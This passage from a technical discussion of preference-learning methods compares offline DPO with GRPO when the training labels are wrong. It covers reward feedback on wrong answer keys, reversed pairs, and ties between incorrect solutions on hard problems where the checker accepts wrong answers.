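Offline DPO differs from GRPO in two ways that have opposite effects on the harm from wrong labels. Under GRPO, a model that starts to favor a wrong key's answer produces it more often and earns more reward. Zhu and Kang observed average rewards 149% higher on wrong labels than on clean ones. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which prevents this feedback within a round, although the next round can restart it. But a reversed pair stays in the set for the whole round, and DPO gives it more weight as the model learns from the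 correctly labelled pairs. The noise levels that GRPO tolerated, such as 30%, therefore don't show how much noise DPO can tolerate.

The likelihood term may make ties more harmful. In a tie between two incorrect solutions, DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but the likelihood term keeps training the model to write the chosen one. The risk is greatest on hard problems, where 73% of the solutions the checker accepted in the example above were incorrect. Pang and colleagues' pairing rule increases the risk, because when only one solution passes the check, it is the chosen one in all ten of the problem's pairs.
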